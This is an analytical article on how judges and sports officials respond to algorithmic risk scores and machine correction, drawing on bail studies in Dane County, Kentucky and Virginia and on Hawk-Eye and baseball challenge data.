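| China | Treat output as reference material | No set disclosure in the judgment | No |
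| Colombia | Check the output and reason independently | That AI was used, and where | No |
| England and Wales | Take personal responsibility | Generally nothing | No |
| US federal courts | Verify output and keep the decision (guidance) | Consider disclosure | No |
| UNESCO | Keep human oversight (guidance) | Be transparent about the use of AI | No |

### Explaining only the overrides

Some laws require judges to explain why they depart from machine advice. Under New Jersey's bail law, a judge who departs from a risk assessment's recommendation when setting release conditions must explain why in the release order, but no such explanation is required for following it.

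Such a rule makes agreement easier even for a conscientious judge. Let *q* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* the harm from a wrong decision of either kind, and *c* the burden of explaining an override, measured on the same scale. Following the recommendation has an expected cost of *qL*, and overriding it costs (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. Overriding is the cheaper choice only when

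*q* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*).

Without the burden, the judge would override whenever the recommendation was more likely wrong than right. If *c* is a fifth of *L*, the judge overrides only when the recommendation is more than 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge has 100 cases in which the recommendation seems 55 per cent likely to be wrong. The judge will follow it in all of them and, if the estimates are accurate, make about 55 mistakes, compared with about 45 if the judge had overridden it every time.

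Having to explain an override in writing takes time, and it also exposes the judge to blame. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it proves right. If a released person commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the tool's advice can cite it in their defense, but a judge who rejected the advice has left a written record of the disagreement that will be widely read.

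The extra burden can still be useful if judges override too readily. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges often rejected recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. A duty to explain might have prevented the least justified overrides. But it would also discourage good ones, and a legislature can't know which effect is larger without comparing outcomes.

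Requiring judges to give reasons for every ruling, as Loomis does for sentences that follow a COMPAS score, reduces the imbalance between accepting machine advice and rejecting it. This requirement works less well when a machine drafts the ruling, because the draft already includes reasons. Only a judge who disagrees with the draft has to write new ones, so agreeing is easier even where the law treats both decisions alike.

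### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He counts Loomis among those that emphasise discretion. All 41 assume that people can catch a system's mistakes, but Green argues that most research shows people cannot do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

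If Green is right, requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. It lets a government adopt a tool with known faults because a person will supposedly correct them, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame that person when something goes wrong. Loomis fits this pattern closely. The court knew nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin and the company kept its formula secret, but still allowed the scores, partly because judges could exercise discretion.

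Green therefore wants the main check to come before a government adopts a tool. The agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the tool was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights, the agency could not use it even with human oversight. The public could then read the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without democratic review and approval. Under these rules, Wisconsin would have had to study COMPAS on its own population before any judge saw a score.

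The best reply is that oversight is often poor because it is badly organised, which courts can improve. The EDPS, which shares many of Green's doubts, says oversight can be meaningful if organisations structure it carefully. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Dane County, the judge sorted defendants better than the recommendations alone would have. Review before adoption can't catch a clerk's mistake in one defendant's record, so someone at the hearing still needs the power to reject the score. A committee that approves tools may also become uncritical, just as a judge who approves drafts may.

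This reply weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee these tools, but it does not affect most of his proposal. He would still allow human oversight, but he wants governments to stop assuming that it works. A court that believes its judges can catch a tool's errors could test this in a trial like Dane County's before adopting the tool, and publish the result.

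## What judges do with a machine's advice

When a judge makes the final decision, a risk score can affect a defendant only by changing that decision. Much of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from American bail hearings, where researchers have compared similar cases decided with and without advice, or by different judges.

### The Dane County trial

A court clerk in Dane County numbered new cases in sequence, and the last digit determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them if the digit was even, and calculated the scores but withheld them if it was odd. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, point out that only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

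The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The analyses published so far cover 1,891 defendants from the first 12 months, about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, with a year of follow-up for each. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

The PSA looks relevant once the hearings are split by what it recommended, even though the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group.

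| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all hearings | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge became harsher when the PSA recommended cash bail and more lenient when it recommended a signature bond, and the two changes cancelled out. Seeing the PSA reduced the judge's disagreements with it from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of hearings, or by about a fifth.

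The true influence may be somewhat larger, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of all hearings can learn which facts raise a score and start to weigh them in the other half too. That would narrow the gap between the groups. An earlier analysis found evidence consistent with one case's group having no effect on the decision in the next, but gradual learning would be harder to detect.

### Whether the advice improved decisions

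A bail judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly because of the selective labels problem.

Random assignment gets around this problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If more of them get signature bonds when the judge sees the PSA, the share getting needless cash bail must fall by the same amount. Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests show how this works.

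| Share of all hearings | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% |

With the PSA, the first kind of mistake fell by about 1.1 percentage points, and the second, needless cash bail for people who stayed out of trouble, fell by about 0.7 points. Together the mistakes fell by just under 2 points, but in groups of this size chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 7 points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method on slightly updated data and found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

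This is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of three or four points, which would be worth having in a county that handles thousands of arrests. The rest of the trial's data should narrow the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where showing the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. That rule reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point.

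### The tool on its own

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but staff had its recommendation for every case, so the researchers could work out much of what would have happened. In 357 hearings the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the defendant's later behaviour is known. In another 159 the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The comparison with the tool deciding alone therefore gives only a range of possible differences.

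Even so, the range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The two did not clearly differ in how many new arrests they failed to prevent. The judge did better overall if a needless demand for cash counts at least 1.78 times as much as a failure to prevent a new arrest. At the lower weights the researchers tried, neither was clearly better.

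Much of this result could come from the county's formula and not from the scores. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. A county that found this too harsh could rewrite the formula without changing the scores, and the revised recommendations might compare better with the judge's decisions. The trial fairly tests the recommendations Dane County chose to give, but it doesn't show whether nine recorded facts predict behaviour better than a judge can.

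The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems have long since surpassed, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge in every group of defendants they examined. No judge saw its answers, so this tested the model as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser.

### Grading judges' overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports much less favourable results for judges. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. The tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court dates and on their risk of new arrests, and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations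 to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

Simply counting the failures among people each judge released would be unfair, because a lenient judge takes more risks on purpose. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85 with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is

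Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the percentage of released people who missed court or were arrested again. A judge who overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people, and who otherwise keeps to its ranking, gets a zero. A positive number means that the judge's own choices made matters worse.

The second term is hard to estimate because some of the 85 lowest-scoring people were in jail. But judges work on a rota, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to them almost at random, and each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and their results show roughly how that whole group would behave if released. The researchers plotted each judge's failure rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per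 cent. They repeated this for each cut-off score.

Without the rota, researchers who assume nothing about the jailed defendants can only place the share of judges who did worse than the tool between 0 and 98 per cent. The rota narrows this to an estimate of 90 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 points. On average, the judges' choices raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues still give the 90 per cent figure in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

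They also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. That figure is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 percentage points and the true share could be below half. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody were released. Releasing everybody would lower the failure rate among those released but raise the number of failures from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

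To test whether judges were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates, Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent ones, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each failure by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. Judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't defend an override by saying that the defendant would have lost a job. Where the law allows such reasons, the same method would wrongly count overrides based on them as poor prediction.

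The method also relies on the line continuing straight to 100 per cent. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcomes most favourable to judges beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse, so the main finding doesn't depend heavily on the line staying straight.

### What the better judges noticed

About one judge in ten did better than the tool. These judges overrode it no less often than their colleagues and had similar experience, politics and backgrounds, except that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to outperform the tool. The differences between judges also lasted, which would not happen if they were due to luck. For every point by which a judge was expected to trail the tool after the first half of her cases, she trailed it by about 0.7 points in the second half.

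Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. They differed in how they used private information, meaning facts the tool ignored. The weaker judges gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted by court staff, which are a good indicator of risk. They were also more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though this has little bearing on risk. They set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment.

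The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk people, and their results did not improve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar finding by Kleinberg and colleagues: bail judges often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor and treated low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. Both findings suggest that a vivid fact can lead judges to neglect a more informative one.

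In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the ability to pay, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The "better" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of performing worse than the tool was below 90 per cent, so a judge with an 85 per cent chance would qualify. The survey therefore compares judges who were almost certainly worse than the tool with judges who may or may not have been. Angelova and colleagues think teaching might help, but the survey doesn't prove that copying the second group's priorities would improve the first group's decisions.

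The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why the city's results seem to contradict Dane County's, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendations as written, including their harshness, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed so that harshness would not affect the comparison. The judges also differed in how much they could learn about a defendant. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from both lawyers. Knowing more gives a judge more opportunity to correct a score, but Dane County's results do not show that the extra information caused the difference.

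### Virginia, and who receives the overrides

Judges have more freedom in sentencing than in bail decisions, because they may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations and that its influence declined over time, according to a summary of their study by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

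That decline is the opposite of what critics often fear, which is that judges will rely on a tool more as it becomes familiar. Virginia's judges may have lost confidence in the scores, or they may have paid less attention to them once the policy was no longer new. Better scores would help in the first case and more reminders in the second, but the decline alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

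The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little or no effect on incarceration rates, which reformers had hoped to lower. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, so some may have changed their practice while many did not, leaving the average almost unchanged.

In Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status and job were associated with overrides towards leniency. But Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read as a possible sign of bias among the judges. The pattern is a serious warning but not proof, because judges may have known something about the cases that was missing from the researchers' data and more common among Black defendants.

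A tool can widen a racial gap in two ways, and a before-and-after comparison of release rates cannot separate them. The tool may recommend leniency for a larger share of white defendants because their recorded histories differ. Or it may make the same recommendation for both groups, but judges may follow it more often for one. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and judges override 10 of the recommendations for the first group and 20 for the second. The whole gap comes from the overrides, so changing how the tool scores defendants would not remove it.

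The findings on race vary by place. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a bail tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in pretrial release. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences, but they did find hints of a gap between the sexes. Women received signature bonds in 79 per cent of hearings without the PSA and 84 per cent with it, while men received them in 74 per cent without it and 72 per cent with it. Changes of this size could be chance.

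Among defendants who posed the same risk, about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller racial gaps than the tool would have. The judges who predicted well also tended to be fairer, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity, although the reviewers considered few of the studies good. These findings give no reason to assume that the racial pattern of a court's decisions will stay the same after it adds a tool. To find out, each court would have to compare overrides across racial groups for people with the same recommendation.

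### When a recommendation gives the judge cover

Judges usually receive a risk score and a recommendation together, so most studies measure their combined effect. Kentucky introduced them separately. Before June 2011, bail judges there could see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, but received no recommendation. A new policy then recommended that they set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same.

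If advice helped judges only by informing them, this policy should have changed little, because they already had the information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found instead that decisions without money bail rose by about 50 per cent in low- and moderate-risk cases. High-risk cases, for which there was no new recommendation, served as the comparison. With invented figures, suppose the share of defendants spared money bail went from 30 to 47 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 12 per cent in the second. The estimated effect is

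(47 − 30) − (12 − 10) = 15 percentage points,

which is half of the original 30. This works if nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time.

The policy also ordered judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably been ignoring, so this order might have changed their decisions too. Albright therefore estimated how often judges were already using the risk level, by comparing their decisions before the policy on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. They were using it in about 80 per cent of cases, by this estimate. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

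A second check covers defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges can see without software that these defendants are low risk, yet decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation takes some of the blame for a mistake off the judge. Judges who care about their reputation have a reason to be too strict, because people notice when someone a judge released commits a crime but can't tell when someone a judge jailed would have been harmless. A recommendation to release weakens that reason, and a recommendation to detain would strengthen it.

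The evidence fits this account, but it also fits others. Judges may have seen the policy as an instruction about what the state wanted, or followed the recommendation because it was the easiest option. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper, treats a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, whatever the reason. Albright's newest summary is also more cautious than the 2025 version, and refers to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" instead of reduced liability. If judges are mainly avoiding blame, the effect should be largest where a new crime would attract the most publicity, and researchers could check whether it is.

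Two other studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations influence decisions. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release, although it changed its risk predictions at the same time. An earlier study of sentencing guidelines looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences, even though the errors had nothing to do with the offender.

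The Kentucky result conflicts less with the American Constitution Society's gloomier one than it seems to, because Albright counted decisions to set money bail, while the society looked at incarceration. Some people whom judges spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway, so sparing them would not have changed the jail population.

### Laboratory experiments

Researchers in a laboratory can ask people for a prediction before and after they see the machine's advice, which no bail court does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report two laboratory studies from 2019. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction in 7 per cent of cases after seeing a tool's answer. Green and Chen found that people who had the tool's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still did considerably worse than the tool alone.

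Most advice gives people no reason to change their decisions because they already agree with it, so a 7 per cent rate of change need not mean they are stubborn. If participants had already agreed with the tool in two-thirds of cases, they would have changed their decisions in about a fifth of the cases where they disagreed. That would be close to the net effect in Dane County, but confirming it would require the study's actual rate of initial agreement.

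With advice, Green and Chen's participants also made fewer false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but the advice affected the two groups unequally when defendants were high-risk. People with no courtroom experience can therefore use a score differently depending on a defendant's race.

These experiments leave out much of what could make a judge accept or reject advice. Participants in such research are often members of the public recruited online, who read a short list of facts and earn money for accurate predictions. They typically get only the information given to the tool, so they know nothing more that would justify an override. The facts are also clear and relevant, whereas a judge must pick them out of police reports, arguments and impressions of the defendant. Most importantly, nobody blames a participant when a released person commits a crime. If Albright is right about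 incentives, experiments without such consequences will miss one of the main ways advice affects judges.

### Ignored advice or hidden influence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges do not seem to rely on them too much. Frequent overrides, the unchanged error rates in Dane County and the fading effect in Virginia support these conclusions. They also cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found what they call small reductions in incarceration. The reported odds ratio of 0.63 would cut an incarceration rate of 40 per cent to about 30 per cent, which is not an especially small reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure deserves little weight.

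Advice changed some decisions in these studies, so the evidence does not support the claim that judges mostly ignore it. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA removed about a fifth of the disagreements, even though the overall bail rate did not change. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when they received a recommendation based on information many of them already had. An average across all cases can hide such effects when advice makes some decisions harsher and others more lenient, or when only some judges respond.

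It is less clear that incentives explain the hidden part. In Dane County, the judge saw either both the scores and the recommendation or neither. In the mid-Atlantic city, the recommendation changed exactly where the score went from 5 to 6, so judges may have been reacting to the score. Only Kentucky separates the scores from the recommendation, and there the policy had the state's authority behind it. A court could settle more of this with a three-group experiment in which judges would see nothing, the scores alone, or the scores with a recommendation. If the second and third groups differed, the recommendation would have an effect beyond that of the scores.

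On present evidence, judges respond to advice selectively, and a recommendation probably affects their decisions in its own right. That response does not necessarily improve the decisions. Dane County's judge came to agree more with the tool without a detectable gain in accuracy, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better by following the advice more closely.

### Other courts and written drafts

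American bail hearings are unusually easy to study because the judge faces a narrow question, decides in minutes and often learns within a year whether a released person came back to court. Other judges have more aims, more time and different pressures. Angelova and colleagues warn that their measure does not fit sentencing well, because a judge may reject a low-risk score for reasons of punishment rather than prediction. The override rate in Dane County is also weak evidence about a Chinese court where a judge's superior may receive an alert about an unusual sentence.

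The size of an effect depends on the tool, the judges and the local law, so other courts should not expect the same change of 5.6 points. The variation between judges seems more general, since it appears in Kentucky, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city. A court that adopts a tool should therefore expect some judges to use it well and others badly. Requiring all judges to follow the tool, or leaving them all to use their discretion, will suit only some.

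This evidence applies less directly to machine-written drafts. Kentucky's experience suggests that a machine has more influence when it proposes a decision than when it only provides information, and a draft goes further by also supplying the reasons. But Virginia's judges paid less attention to their tool over time, and judges who often found errors in drafts might do the same.

The best bail judges improved on the tool by using facts it did not have, but a model that drafts a judgment may have read the entire file. A judge who reads only the draft then has less information than the model and little basis for overriding it. A judge who has heard the witnesses or read the file independently is in a stronger position. Whether judges study the case before they see the draft could therefore matter as much as their power to reject it.

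Dane County's method would also work for studying draft rulings, although its results do not apply to them. A court could have the system prepare a draft in every case, show it to the judge in a random half, and compare how often the final ruling matches the draft in each half. This would measure how much judges defer to the drafts, but not whether the drafts improved the rulings.

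## How officials change their calls when a machine can correct them

An official under machine review makes the initial call without seeing the machine's answer, whereas a bail judge sees the risk score before deciding. The machine can still influence the official's call, because the official knows it may be reversed in front of the whole stadium.

Officials might watch more closely, which would reduce mistakes in both directions. They might relax because the machine will catch their errors, which would increase mistakes in both directions. Or they might see as well as before but favor one call when unsure, making one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. That last change may not show up in the overall error rate.

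### Tennis before and after challenges

*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) reported that tennis officials made 8 per cent fewer mistakes on close balls once players could challenge calls, and that they came to care 37 per cent more about wrongly calling a ball out. Most press accounts describe this version. A November 2026 revision, renamed *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, still reports a shift from wrongly calling balls out to wrongly calling them in, but it treats the gain in overall accuracy as unproven and omits the model that produced the 37 per cent figure.

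Some tournaments used Hawk-Eye for television and record-keeping before they let players challenge, so the same kind of tracking covers both periods. The researchers used 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 of them without challenges and 589 with. The records show where each ball bounced and who won the point, but not what the officials called, so the researchers had to work that out:

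- If a player hit the ball out but won the point, or if play went on for at least three more strokes, an official had wrongly let the ball stand as in.
- If every shot in a point landed in and the last player to hit the ball still lost, an official had wrongly called that last ball out. The same is true if a first serve landed in and the server had to serve again.

For matches with challenges, the researchers first matched the tour's challenge records to individual points so that they could restore the calls Hawk-Eye had overturned. They checked this matching against video of 43 matches and found that it had assigned about 5 per cent of the challenges to the wrong point. The method let them grade unchallenged calls as well as challenged ones.

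| Where the ball landed | Change in wrong calls once players could challenge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm out | +8.6 points | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm in | −4.1 points | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm in | −7.7 points | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without challenges, officials had wrongly called in about a quarter of the balls that landed just out, so a rise of 8.6 points is an increase of about a third. The fall of 4.1 points on the other side could easily be chance. The comparison between the two sides is firmer. The average fall for balls up to 40 mm in was 5.9 points, and

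8.6 − (−5.9) = 14.5 points,

a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (*p* = 0.034). For all balls within 20 mm of the line, officials called 42.8 per cent in without challenges and 49.0 per cent with them. Hawk-Eye itself misplaces some balls that close to the line, but it did so in both periods, so its errors are an unlikely cause of the change.

Over the wider band of 100 mm on either side of the line, the raw counts look like this.

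| Per 100 initial calls | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences in the matches and shots, accuracy was 1.1 points higher overall, but the standard error of 0.8 makes this too uncertain to count as a gain. There is no sign that accuracy fell.

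### Why "in" became the safer call

If an official wrongly calls a ball in and a player stops to challenge, Hawk-Eye shows the ball out and the point ends with a clear winner. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it stops a rally that the players cannot resume. Once the call is overturned, the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the player who challenged, and one of the players is likely to be angry about the decision.

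A simple calculation shows how this could change calls without changing anyone's eyesight. Let *p* be the official's estimate of the chance that the ball was in, *A* the cost to the official of a wrong "in" call and *B* the cost of a wrong "out" call. Calling the ball in has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and calling it out has an expected cost of *pB*, so "in" is the better call when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

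If the two mistakes are equally unpleasant, the official calls "in" when the ball seems more than 50 per cent likely to be in. If a wrong "out" becomes 37 per cent worse than a wrong "in", that threshold drops to 1 / 2.37, or about 42 per cent. The official would then switch from "out" to "in" on a ball that seems 45 per cent likely to be in.

A leading official of the period told Almog and colleagues that nobody had instructed officials to call more balls in. Within matches, officials became more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely to after it overturned an "in" call. The effect of each extra overturn was 8.9 percentage points larger for "out" calls than for "in" calls.

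Part of that could come from being challenged rather than from being overturned. The researchers therefore compared overturned calls with challenged calls that Hawk-Eye upheld. An overturned "out" was followed by a further shift of 11.5 points towards "in", and an overturned "in" by a further shift of 6.7 points towards "out", though the second figure could be due to chance. On this comparison, the difference between the two responses is no longer statistically clear. So there is better evidence that officials move away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye has just exposed than that they react more strongly to a wrong "out". The challenged calls are also not a random sample, because players choose which calls to challenge. And the data do not identify the officials, so a different line judge may have made the later call.

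Officials leaned towards calling "in", even though players' challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6 per cent of wrong "out" calls. Leaning towards "out" would have led to fewer reversals, so officials were not simply trying to keep the number of overturns down. Their choice makes sense if having an "out" call overturned is much more unpleasant than having an "in" call overturned.

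Learning could also explain the shift. Without challenges, officials wrongly called balls out much more often than they wrongly called them in, a bias consistent with research on how people see moving objects. With challenges, the two mistakes were almost equally common. Replays may have taught officials that they had been calling too many balls out, and they may have adjusted without any thought of embarrassment. The shift grew over time, which is consistent with learning, but it would also have grown if officials were slowly discovering how unpleasant an overturned "out" call could be.

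### How firm the tennis result is

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. The data include only seven tournaments without challenges, nearly all earlier than the 28 with them, and a larger share of those seven were top-tier events. Anything else that changed officiating between 2005 and 2008 could have contributed to the result. Shot speed and distance from the line were similar in both periods, and adjusting for such differences hardly changed the result.

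A stricter test uses only the 17 tournaments observed both with and without challenges, such as Miami and Indian Wells. The gap then falls from 14.5 points to 10.2, which could be chance (*p* = 0.152). Leaving out any one tournament gives a gap between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no single tournament produces the result. The direction is consistent, but the size is uncertain, and the evidence that challenges cause the gap is only moderately strong.

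The shift also looks clearer in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, when tournaments tend to use their better officials. Skilled officials may have less need to lean either way because they are less often unsure, but the researchers did not formally test the difference between rounds.

### Baseball's umpires in 2026

Baseball's challenge system offers a second test, with far more calls. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million balls and called strikes from 2015 to August 2026. They measured every season against the 2026 zone and recalculated where older pitches had crossed the middle of the plate, because the league used to report locations at the front. For pitches within three inches of an edge of the zone, they fitted

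P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + α)/σ)).

Here *d* is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was, α is how far beyond the edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ describes how gradually calls change from ball to strike. With a σ of 0.82 inches, an umpire calls a strike 73 per cent of the time on a pitch 0.82 inches inside their own boundary, and 27 per cent on one the same distance outside it. An umpire who leans towards calling balls has a smaller α, and one who judges locations more precisely has a smaller σ.

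Umpires' calls had already been changing for years, so Lee and colleagues extended the 2015–2025 trend by a year and compared it with what happened. The boundary of the zone umpires called moved further inwards than the trend predicted at the bottom and both sides, but not at the top. Precision stayed close to its trend. The changes in mistakes near the edge are consistent with these results.

| Pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike, 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone but called a ball, 2015–25 | 2026 |
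|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Incorrect strike calls became much rarer, while incorrect ball calls stayed about as common, except on changeups, where they increased. Part of the drop in incorrect strike calls comes from improvement that was already under way, since the older figures are an average over eleven seasons.

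This result is harder to attribute to challenges than the tennis result, because baseball introduced challenges and a new strike zone in the same season, while the lines on a tennis court did not change. Lee and colleagues adjust for the difference between the old and new definitions of the zone, but they cannot tell how much umpires changed their calls because players could challenge them and how much because the league wanted a different zone. Earlier research by Bradbury, which they cite, found that umpires under an older camera system responded to the league's directives.

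That objection applies less to how umpires respond to individual overturns, because the zone's definition does not change during a game. After ABS turned a called ball into a strike, umpires became more willing to call strikes near the same edge for the rest of that game, compared with games in which ABS had upheld the call. After it turned a strike into a ball, they seemed to move the other way, but that change could be chance. Neither shift was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. If umpires were learning permanently from each correction, the shift should have carried over, although a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

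Some mistakes are also more likely than others to bring a public correction. Catchers and pitchers dispute called balls, while batters dispute called strikes. By mid-June 2026, Baseball Reference had counted 2,296 challenges by catchers and 2,064 by batters. ABS had overturned 1,395 called balls and 978 called strikes. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues that Almog and colleagues cite, addresses this uneven pressure.

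The calculation used for tennis can also estimate the effect of this pressure. Suppose the fielding side gets half of all wrong balls overturned and batters get a quarter of wrong strikes overturned. An umpire who cared only about avoiding overturns would call a strike whenever he thought the pitch had more than a 33 per cent chance of being one (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50)). That would widen the called zone, but it shrank in 2026. The new definition may have outweighed the pressure, or umpires may not make calls this way. A better test than comparing seasons would be to compare the same umpires' calls when the catcher challenges often and when he rarely does.

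### Pivotal calls and famous players

Umpires favoured the less consequential mistake long before anyone could ask a machine to correct their calls. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed more than a million pitches from 2009 to 2011. When a batter already had two strikes, the chance of another called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. With three balls, umpires called a larger strike zone. Etan Green told Stanford Magazine that umpires seemed reluctant to make pivotal calls, those that produce an out or a walk.

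With challenges in place in 2026, umpires still called the widest zone with three balls and no strikes and the tightest with two strikes and no balls, according to Lee and colleagues. But the called zone was smaller across all counts. This brought umpires closer to the official zone with three balls, but with two strikes it could take an already small zone further from it.

Favouritism towards established players changed more. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for the season's leading players, generally had the advantage of a smaller called zone than other batters. In 2026 the gap narrowed considerably. Star pitchers had tended to get a wider zone, and that difference seems to have narrowed too, though the evidence is weaker. An umpire may favour stars without realising it, and knowing that a camera can check the call might make him focus more on the ball and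 less on who the player is. The new zone may again have contributed.

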